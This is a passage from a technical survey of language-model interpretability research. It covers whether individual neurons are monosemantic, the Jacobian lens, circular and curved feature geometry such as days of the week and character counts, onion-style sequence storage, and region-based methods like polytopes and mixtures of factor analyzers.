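Single neurons looked less interpretable in language models than in image models. *Towards Monosemanticity* judged that neurons are the most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding. In its one-layer transformer, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the human rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, an OpenAI project used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL. To score each description, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text, five that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Only about 1,700 descriptions produced predictions with a correlation of at least 0.8 with the real activations.

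Even those descriptions were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of them on new sentences. The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted the descriptions. Among these 300, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores did no better on this test. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers, but it can still get a perfect score because "2001" is rare and will hardly ever appear in five random pieces of text.

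Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons to produce its answers. They gave it prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced one neuron's value with its value from a prompt about a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions to the output. However, if a concept depends on many neurons, replacing one neuron's value may not change the answer, even if that neuron's description is right.

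By then many researchers had moved to SAEs, but work on neurons continued and the descriptions improved. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported that they were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures.

### The two poles of a neuron

The recent work gives as much attention to what a neuron adds to the residual stream as to what activates it. The formula for an MLP block in the first section can be rewritten one neuron at a time, as

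$$m=b_2+\sum_i a_i\,w_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its column of the output weights $W_2$. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the common names for the two halves of a neuron. The key is the vector that the neuron compares with its input, and the value is the vector $w_i$ that it adds to the residual stream. Only the amount varies from token to token. The vector itself stays the same.

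In most recent language models a neuron has two keys, $g_i$ and $u_i$, in a design called SwiGLU:

$$a_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If $g_i\cdot h$ is 2 and $u_i\cdot h$ is 3, the activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.3. If $u_i\cdot h$ is −3 instead, the activation is −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its vector instead of adding it. If $g_i\cdot h$ is −4, the gate is nearly shut, and the activation is only about 0.2 in size whether $u_i\cdot h$ is 3 or −3. A single neuron can therefore do two jobs, one with positive activations and another with negative ones. Researchers now often describe these two poles separately. A method that doesn't separate them will find some neurons polysemantic only because their two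 poles do different jobs.

### Ninety per cent with one main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew much of the case that *Zoom In* had helped to make, presenting the new view as a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many also have minor, related side jobs. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The 2023 OpenAI project, which Cammarata had started, rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The model, tools and standard have all changed since then, and the two figures don't show how much each change contributed to the difference.

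Cammarata also proposes that neurons look polysemantic because of what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins responding to something related to what it already responds to, then to something related to that. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small, but the resulting mixture looks odd to someone who sees only the final neuron. Under superposition, by contrast, a network may combine any features that rarely occur together, so knowing one feature a neuron responds to would give almost no clue to the others.

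The argument for polysemantic neurons began with InceptionV1, but Cammarata attributes that network's polysemantic neurons to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions of the network had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, where larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. This counts against the idea that unrelated concepts share neurons because there are too few, which predicts the strangest mixtures in the smallest networks. *Zoom In* also described a circuit that spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons, which became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron uses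 that combination. This evidence comes from a small image network and rests mostly on one researcher's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

### How many neurons a model needs

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested some of this more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. At every layer and token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations. The weak activations in between matter little to the output, so a description of a neuron can leave most of them out.

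The researchers then looked at which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped cases with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important activations serve only a few functions, which a short description can cover.

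AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways. First, another model used each description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. Like the GPT-4 scores of 2023, this test can miss descriptions that are too broad, because the comparison passages were random text. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "western US states" would also do well, since random text rarely mentions other western states.

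Second, the model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the missing neuron with the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test is harder because an overly broad description would produce activation in the wrong places, and because the test measures the effect on the network's own output. Third, the descriptions could be used to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

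All the figures for removing neurons came from a single model. In late November 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (posted by a group called inneratom-ai) repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which have one MLP block per layer and no router. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token.

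| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The small share that Tigges and colleagues found also depends on which neurons they counted. Their model has one expert that is active on every token, and they left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12%.

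The router may also account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective only on the tokens that the router sent to their expert. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar points, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the separation between kinds of token came from the router. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

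A count of 286,000 neurons is consistent with the claim that each neuron has one function. If large models divide a general car neuron into many specific ones, they may well need more neurons to represent the same scene. But the count makes the claim less useful, because nobody can explain why a model produced a word by reading 286,000 descriptions, even if each one is correct.

### Circuits for a single behaviour

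Far fewer neurons may be enough when the question is about one behaviour instead of everything the model does with a token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They measured this preference $m$ as the difference between the two words' scores. To test a proposed set of neurons, or circuit, $C$, they replaced every other neuron's activation with its average over the dataset and computed

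$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the preference of the complete model and $m(\varnothing)$ is what remains when averages replace all the neurons. If the full model prefers the right verb by 5, the model with only averages by 1, and the circuit by 4.8, the faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. A second score, completeness, does the reverse. It replaces the circuit and keeps everything else, and should be close to 0. If it isn't, other neurons can do the same job without the circuit.

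To choose the neurons, Arora and colleagues used pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. They estimated each neuron's effect from how much its activation differed between the two sentences and how quickly the preference changed with that activation. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures when tested on sentences not used to choose them. Circuits built from SAE latents did equally well.

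Earlier comparisons had found neurons much worse than SAEs. Arora and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the earlier work's use of the entries of the MLP block's output as neurons. By that point, the weights $W_2$ have mixed the neurons together, and the architecture doesn't single out the resulting entries any more than it does the axes of the residual stream. Circuits built from these entries needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from the neurons themselves. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap with SAEs.

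Verb agreement is a simple rule, and the test sentences follow four templates. The researchers also tried questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, including the step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations. However, a small circuit for one task shows only that a few neurons control that task, and those neurons may also have other functions.

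### Reading what a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines neurons' outputs to investigate whether they have other functions. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by these inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Its automated description, which is based on when it activates, doesn't mention John.

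To read an output vector in words, Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The simplest way to read a vector from a middle layer is to multiply it by the unembeddings, as though it came from the last layer. This often gives nonsense, because the layers in between also transform the vector. The J-lens approximates their average effect with one matrix per layer,

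$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The derivative measures how much a small change to the activation at token $t$ in layer $\ell$ changes the final activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers many token positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembeddings gives each vocabulary word a score, and the highest-scoring words are the reading.

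The matrix can change how a vector should be interpreted, as the four-word vocabulary from the section on training shows. Without the matrix, the vector (0, 1) seems to mean "French", because it raises the scores of "roi" and "reine" and doesn't change those of the two English words. But if the later layers turn (0, 1) into (1, −1) on average, it raises the scores of "queen" and "reine" instead, so the correct interpretation is "female".

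There is evidence that models use the directions the lens finds. *J-Space* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6.

Shone and Dunlap used this tool and also switched neurons off. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In their study of how models recall facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to that fact. The need to change many neurons would explain why Huang and colleagues saw no effect from swapping one at a time.

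The 1% covers only what the J-lens can express. Each of its directions stands for a single token, so it captures concepts poorly when they have no one-token name. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model, and Barez and colleagues note that they collapse towards the model's next output in the last layers. The lens can also miss information that a model uses but isn't about to put into words. When researchers used the lens to replace "Spanish" with "French", Claude named a French author instead of a Spanish one but kept writing fluent Spanish. Whatever keeps the text in Spanish doesn't depend on the direction the lens found. A neuron could add information the lens misses along with a word it can read, and would still appear to add only one concept.

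### What counts as one job

Cammarata counts neuron poles by what they respond to and why, while Shone and Dunlap count cases by what a neuron adds. The "John" neuron has two functions by one standard and one by the other, so neither figure can be used to confirm the other.

Even within a single standard, the answer depends on which activations the researcher counts. Cammarata makes this point in a note on the 90% figure. A neuron for the *Titanic* is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines, so including weak activations adds more related topics. The same neuron also seemed to respond to unrelated things, until a closer look showed that it often activates when the next word will be "boat", a pattern the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata doesn't think the exact number matters much, and cares more about why things share a neuron.

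Tigges and colleagues likewise argue that responses can look unrelated until someone understands the computation they support. This is true of the "John" neuron, but someone who keeps looking for a connection between two topics will usually find one, and could then count almost any neuron as having one function. Network Dissection avoided this problem by fixing its list of concepts in advance, but this meant it could not detect concepts outside the list. Researchers can also check a proposed concept by testing predictions. If "cat faces and car fronts" really are one concept, researchers should be able to use its description to predict which new images will activate the neuron, including images chosen because they nearly fit.

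Other researchers still assume that many neurons are polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that many neurons respond to several different, often unrelated patterns, and that giving each one a single description produces vague generalisations. A vague description can make a neuron seem to respond to one pattern when it responds to several. The inneratom-ai group says it will test the 90% claim with its own labelling study.

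### Neurons and directions together

Even if neurons are more interpretable than random directions, other directions might be more interpretable still. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared the most important neurons in AlexNet with its most important principal components. The first principal component is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction in which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones. A few of these components accounted for much of the variation in the layer and strongly affected the network's output. People in a user study found them significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

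This is compatible with the rotation test in *Network Dissection*, which also used AlexNet. A random rotation mixes the neurons without regard to the data, while principal components follow patterns in the data that involve many neurons. Dey and colleagues draw their conclusion only for networks like AlexNet, which dates from 2012. If Cammarata is right that older designs caused much of the mess, Dey and colleagues' result may not carry over to current models. The evidence from language models, in turn, may not apply to every kind of network.

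The neurons account and the directions account also overlap. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so a neuron with one function provides a direction for that function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. They found that the output vectors of suitable neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

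The relation works in the other direction too. Suppose a researcher takes the outputs of one MLP block and computes the difference-in-means vector for a concept. The block's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' vectors, so the difference is

$$\bar m^{\,\text{with}}-\bar m^{\,\text{without}}=\sum_i\big(\bar a_i^{\,\text{with}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{without}}\big)\,w_i$$

where the bars stand for averages over inputs with and without the concept. Every such direction is therefore a combination of neuron directions, and the two accounts disagree about how many neurons it takes. If French text raises one neuron's average activation by 2 and leaves the rest unchanged, the direction for French is that neuron's vector. If it changes the averages of 5,000 neurons by a little each, a direction for French still exists, but no neuron is the place where the network keeps it.

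Current language models also have more neurons in a layer than the residual stream has dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer and 4,096 residual stream dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Even if each neuron represented exactly one concept, some concepts would overlap in the residual stream. The concepts might not be separate from one another either. Image networks, for example, contain sets of neurons that detect curves at different angles, and each neuron covers only part of a continuous range.

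## The case for subspaces, curves and regions

A curve in an image can have any orientation, and a full rotation returns it to its starting point. A single neuron or direction is an awkward way to represent this angle because its value can only increase or decrease. Many researchers think that networks instead represent such concepts as shapes in activation space, including rings, twisting curves and clusters with their own positions. The best-known example is the days of the week.

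### Days on a circle

Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle, with Monday at angle 0. Counting Monday as day 0, day $\alpha$ is at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

The first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. Some other directions give all seven days different values, but none keeps every day next to both its neighbours, because the week is a cycle and a line is not. In the plane, moving two days forward is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day.

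Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open language models. To count as a counterexample to one-dimensional features, a circle must be more than two such features side by side. They therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that either vary independently, so that

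$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$$

or are never active together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so they would split in the first way. Dog breeds with an axis each would split in the second, since a dog has only one breed. The circle of days doesn't split in either way. If the first coordinate is 0.62, the second has to be 0.78 or −0.78, and rotating the axes doesn't remove the dependence.

Real activations never meet such definitions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. The first measures how well one coordinate predicts the other, at the rotation where it predicts least. The second is the largest share of points that fall in a thin band around a line. To find candidates, they grouped the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters with similar directions and scored the activations reconstructed from each cluster. The clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth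 century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. But the researchers had already spotted these three by eye, and they couldn't tell whether the other high-scoring clusters meant anything. The search is therefore better evidence for a few good examples than for a general rule.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 day questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the 144 month questions, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 day questions and 10 month questions right, so having a circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

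In the intervention, the researchers used a linear probe to map the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on the circle. They moved that point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

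These experiments show that the models read the starting day from the plane, but not how they add two days to it. According to *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), later work by Feucht and colleagues found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for the calculation. The title of Feucht and colleagues' work attributes Llama's answers to base-10 addition. Moving the starting day would change the answer whether the model used the circle or base-10 addition.

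### Seven points or a ring

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that when a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, the positions between the days also have meaning. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues saw similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but doubt that the shifts represent the time of day. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Of the variation with clock time, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the ring.

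They also steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along a direction for "late" outside the plane made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and a step towards "early" made it 1.8 hours earlier.

When a prompt was ambiguous between two days of the week, the activation usually stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the ring, instead of settling halfway between the two. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters once Gupta and colleagues subtracted a shift that context caused in all seven days together. This shift accounted for much of the spread seen before the subtraction.

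Their last piece of evidence is how strongly later layers react to a small change at each point on the ring. They measured this with

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_{28}}{\partial h_{2}} \right\rVert_F$$

which combines the effects of small changes to every entry of the layer-2 activation on every entry of the layer-28 activation. The reaction was weakest at the seven days and stronger between them. As a result, moving around the ring at a constant speed changed the output in steps. Earlier work had found smooth changes, but it had steered close to the output, where later layers have little chance to turn a gradual change into a step.

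The steps arise partly because the model can output tokens for the seven days but has none for values in between. Days are also discrete, so the result may not carry over to a concept like colour. But the result means that a smooth curve fitted through a few averages is not evidence that the model has a continuous variable.

### Counting characters on a curve

Character counts offer a stronger case for a curve, because they take many values and researchers have traced how a model uses them. Many texts, such as old emails and court rulings, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a language model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how many fit, and how long the next word is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

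The averages of the residual stream after the second layer, one for each count from 1 to 150, lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Yet a linear probe on the previous layer predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Both can be true, as on a spiral staircase. If the points are $(\cos t, \sin t, t)$, the third coordinate gives $t$ exactly, even though the points wind around. A nonlinear probe couldn't improve on that, so comparing the two probes wouldn't reveal the winding. This makes the results for latitude and longitude in Llama 2 weaker evidence, because linear probes doing about as well as nonlinear ones shows only that a linear readout exists. The places could still lie on a curved sheet.

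Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve suits the task better than a line. The first is that if neighbouring counts on a line are far enough apart to distinguish despite noise, the vector for 150 has to be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers handle this badly, since most rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block uses it. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep its points apart while their vectors stay similar in length.

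The second reason is comparison. An attention head compares two tokens with a dot product. If the count $i$ and the line width $k$ were both positions along a line, the product $ik$ would simply grow with each of them, and nothing special would happen near the end of a line. On a circle with $\omega$ degrees per character, a head can rotate one of the two before comparing them, which gives

$$\cos\big(\omega(i+\varepsilon-k)\big)$$

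This is largest when the count is $\varepsilon$ characters short of the width, whatever the width is. The model's real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate it in this way. Several heads use different offsets because a single head's output is similar when 5 and when 17 characters remain.

Interventions support this account. Setting the six-dimensional subspace to zero substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a sentence whose real count was 42, replacing the count within those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Near the output, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary there predicts line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91, so this computation on curves ends in a linear readout, as the directions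 account predicts.

The curve can also be described in terms of directions. Gurnee and colleagues first noticed it through ten latents from a relative of the SAE, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and together they reproduce the curve closely. Both descriptions are accurate. The curve is simpler, but the researchers had to know that the variable was a character count before they could draw it.

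### Position stored by size

In all these examples, making a vector longer doesn't change its meaning. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a case where it does. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens. The smallest networks stored each token as a vector's direction and the token's position in the sequence as the vector's length.

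Suppose the token A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), and the scales for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

$$1\cdot(1,0)+0.1\cdot(0,1)+0.01\cdot(1,0)=(1.01,\ 0.1)$$

The largest part of this vector is A, so the network outputs A. It then subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1). B is now largest, so the network outputs B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which gives the final A. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. No direction corresponds to "the third token", because the first and third tokens both lie along (1, 0).

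To test this, they tried to change one token in memory and see whether the network repeated the edited sequence. One method was based on a linear subspace for each position, and another on a linear subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The onion method instead added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives the accuracy for networks with different memory sizes.

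| Method | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The evidence comes from the first two columns, where both linear methods fail. The onion method also works on large networks that have linear subspaces, probably because its scales can imitate them, so its success there is weak evidence. In the 64-number networks, a nonlinear probe also failed to read the whole sequence at once, and only decoders that removed each token after reading it succeeded.

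The network seems to use the onion because space is limited. Giving all 30 tokens a separate direction at each position would take nearly 300 directions in 64 dimensions, while the onion needs only 30. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models, which have many more features than dimensions, might face a similar constraint, but they didn't test any. The onion is useful only for reading a sequence in order, and the standard rescaling in transformers discards much of the information in a vector's length. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) proposes a modified version for networks that repeat real words, in which a token's vector shrinks and rotates with its position, tracing a spiral.

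### One concept in several clusters

A concept may also occupy parts of activation space that are far apart. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) describe a classifier trained to separate tigers, zebras, lions and cows, but not to separate striped animals from plain ones. If the average activations are (1, 1) for tigers, (−1, −1) for zebras, (1, −1) for lions and (−1, 1) for cows, the striped and plain animals have the same mean, (0, 0), and no straight line separates the two groups.

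Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the line with a measure of how close an activation $h$ is to examples of each kind:

$$\rho(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\kappa(h,h_n^{+})-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\kappa(h,h_n^{-})$$

Here $h_n^{+}$ and $h_n^{-}$ are the activations for $N$ examples with the concept and $N$ without it. The function $\kappa$ is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. With $\kappa=\exp(-\text{distance}^2)$ and one example of each animal, a new point at (0.9, 0.9) scores 0.49 for closeness to the striped examples and 0.03 for closeness to the plain ones. The difference is positive, so the point lies in the region for stripes. In practice, the method fits a classifier with a curved boundary, which is faster than comparing each point with every example.

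These classifiers recognised concepts in new data more accurately than linear ones on handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, especially in later layers. They also led to different conclusions about which concepts the networks associate with each class. TCAV, the earlier method based on directions, linked American crows with yellow wings. The regional score, TCAR, is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. It tracked the true share of examples that have the concept more closely than TCAV did, with correlations of 0.86 to 1.00 compared with 0.52 to 0.74.

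This comparison favours TCAR by design. If a classifier labels a concept accurately, the proportion of crows it labels as yellow-winged will match the true proportion. TCAV measures how a small step along a direction affects the prediction. That effect needn't match the proportion of yellow-winged crows, and TCAR doesn't measure any effect on the prediction. The stripes example has another problem because the region consists of the tiger cluster and the zebra cluster, and the network may have no variable for what they have in common.

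### Regions that the network draws

A network's nonlinear functions divide activation space into regions, so researchers don't have to supply the boundaries. For example, two neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(y-1)$ switch on when $x$ and $y$, respectively, exceed 1. The lines $x=1$ and $y=1$ therefore cut the plane into four regions, and within each region the layer applies a single linear map plus a constant. With more neurons and layers, the regions become many-sided shapes called polytopes, each identified by the list of neurons that are on.

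Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, propose polytopes as a better basic unit than directions. They first argue that scaling up an activation can change the direction of the next layer's output. Suppose two neurons each subtract 1 from their input and output zero if the result is negative. The activation (0.8, 0.6) turns neither neuron on. Doubling it gives the output (0.6, 0.2), and tripling it gives (1.4, 0.8), which points in another direction. Black and colleagues also scaled up an image network's activations for a photograph of a cougar until the network classified it as a cheetah. A direction can therefore have a reliable meaning only within some range of lengths, and the directions account doesn't specify that range.

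"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" studies polytopes, which are regions of activation space where the network is approximately affine. It reports that groups of nearby polytopes in image and language models tend to have a single meaning, and that polytope boundaries are denser where the meaning changes. Grouping is necessary because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence isn't evidence that concepts occupy them. The paper's argument that scaling an activation can change its meaning is also weaker for transformers, which rescale most activations anyway.

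### A map made of clusters

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, whose method of steering towards a cluster's centre appeared in the first section, look for regions in the activations themselves, without labels. They use a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s that treats each activation as

$$x=\mu_k+W_k z+\epsilon$$

The vector $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$. The columns of $W_k$ are the directions in which activations vary within that region, $z$ gives the position along each direction, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Each region is therefore a cloud of activations that stretches further in some directions than in others.

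To assign a point, the method compares how well the regions explain it. The weight of region $k$ is

$$R_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_j,C_j)},\qquad C_k=W_kW_k^{\top}+\Psi$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common the region is, $\mathcal N$ is the bell-shaped density of its cloud, $C_k$ describes the cloud's shape and $\Psi$ the noise. Suppose two equally common regions have centres (0, 0) and (5, 0). The first has a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the second has the reverse. The point (3, 0) is closer to the second centre, but it lies along the first cloud's long axis, so the first region gets a weight of 0.82. If the noise has a variance of 1 in each direction, the method attributes (2.67, 0) of the point's offset from the first centre to local variation, and the rest to noise.

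Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, to 100 million activations at each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The regions ranged from broad ones that covered a theme such as films to narrow ones such as a region for the word "National". Moving an activation to the centre of the "National" region made the model more likely to predict words such as "Association" and "Museum", while the region's local directions separated sports leagues from committees.

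With more regions, a larger share were narrow. In Llama, most stayed broad even at 32,000, whereas Gemma's shifted towards single words. As with SAEs, how broad the regions are depends partly on how many the researcher chooses. A single region also needn't match a whole concept. Emotions, for example, were spread across neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and so on. When a language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three.

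Shafran and colleagues tested whether the regions affect the model's answers, using a benchmark where a method must find the part of an activation that holds a given variable. If the method has found the correct part, replacing it should change the model's answer in the expected way. The four variables are an entity's continent, language and country, and the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Masking learns from labels which entries of the activation to replace, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the best subspace. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

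| Model | Variable | SAE | Mixture | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
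| | Multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE in every row, but DAS beat the mixture in six of the eight. The SAE and mixture scores also depend on labels, which the researchers used to choose the relevant components. When the researchers removed the local directions in Gemma and used only the centres, the mixture still scored 86% on continents but fell from 80% to 39% on multiple choice. So the region an activation falls in is enough to identify a continent, while the position of the right answer depends on where the activation lies within its region.

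To test steering, the researchers moved the activation towards a region's centre and scored how well the model's continuation of "I think that" expressed the region's theme. The median score was about double that of SAE latents in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although one Llama layer did less well. In most settings, the centres also beat difference-in-means vectors computed from labelled examples. Prompting and ReFT-r1, which trains its steering directions on labelled examples, did better than the centres. Increasing the number of regions didn't consistently improve the scores.

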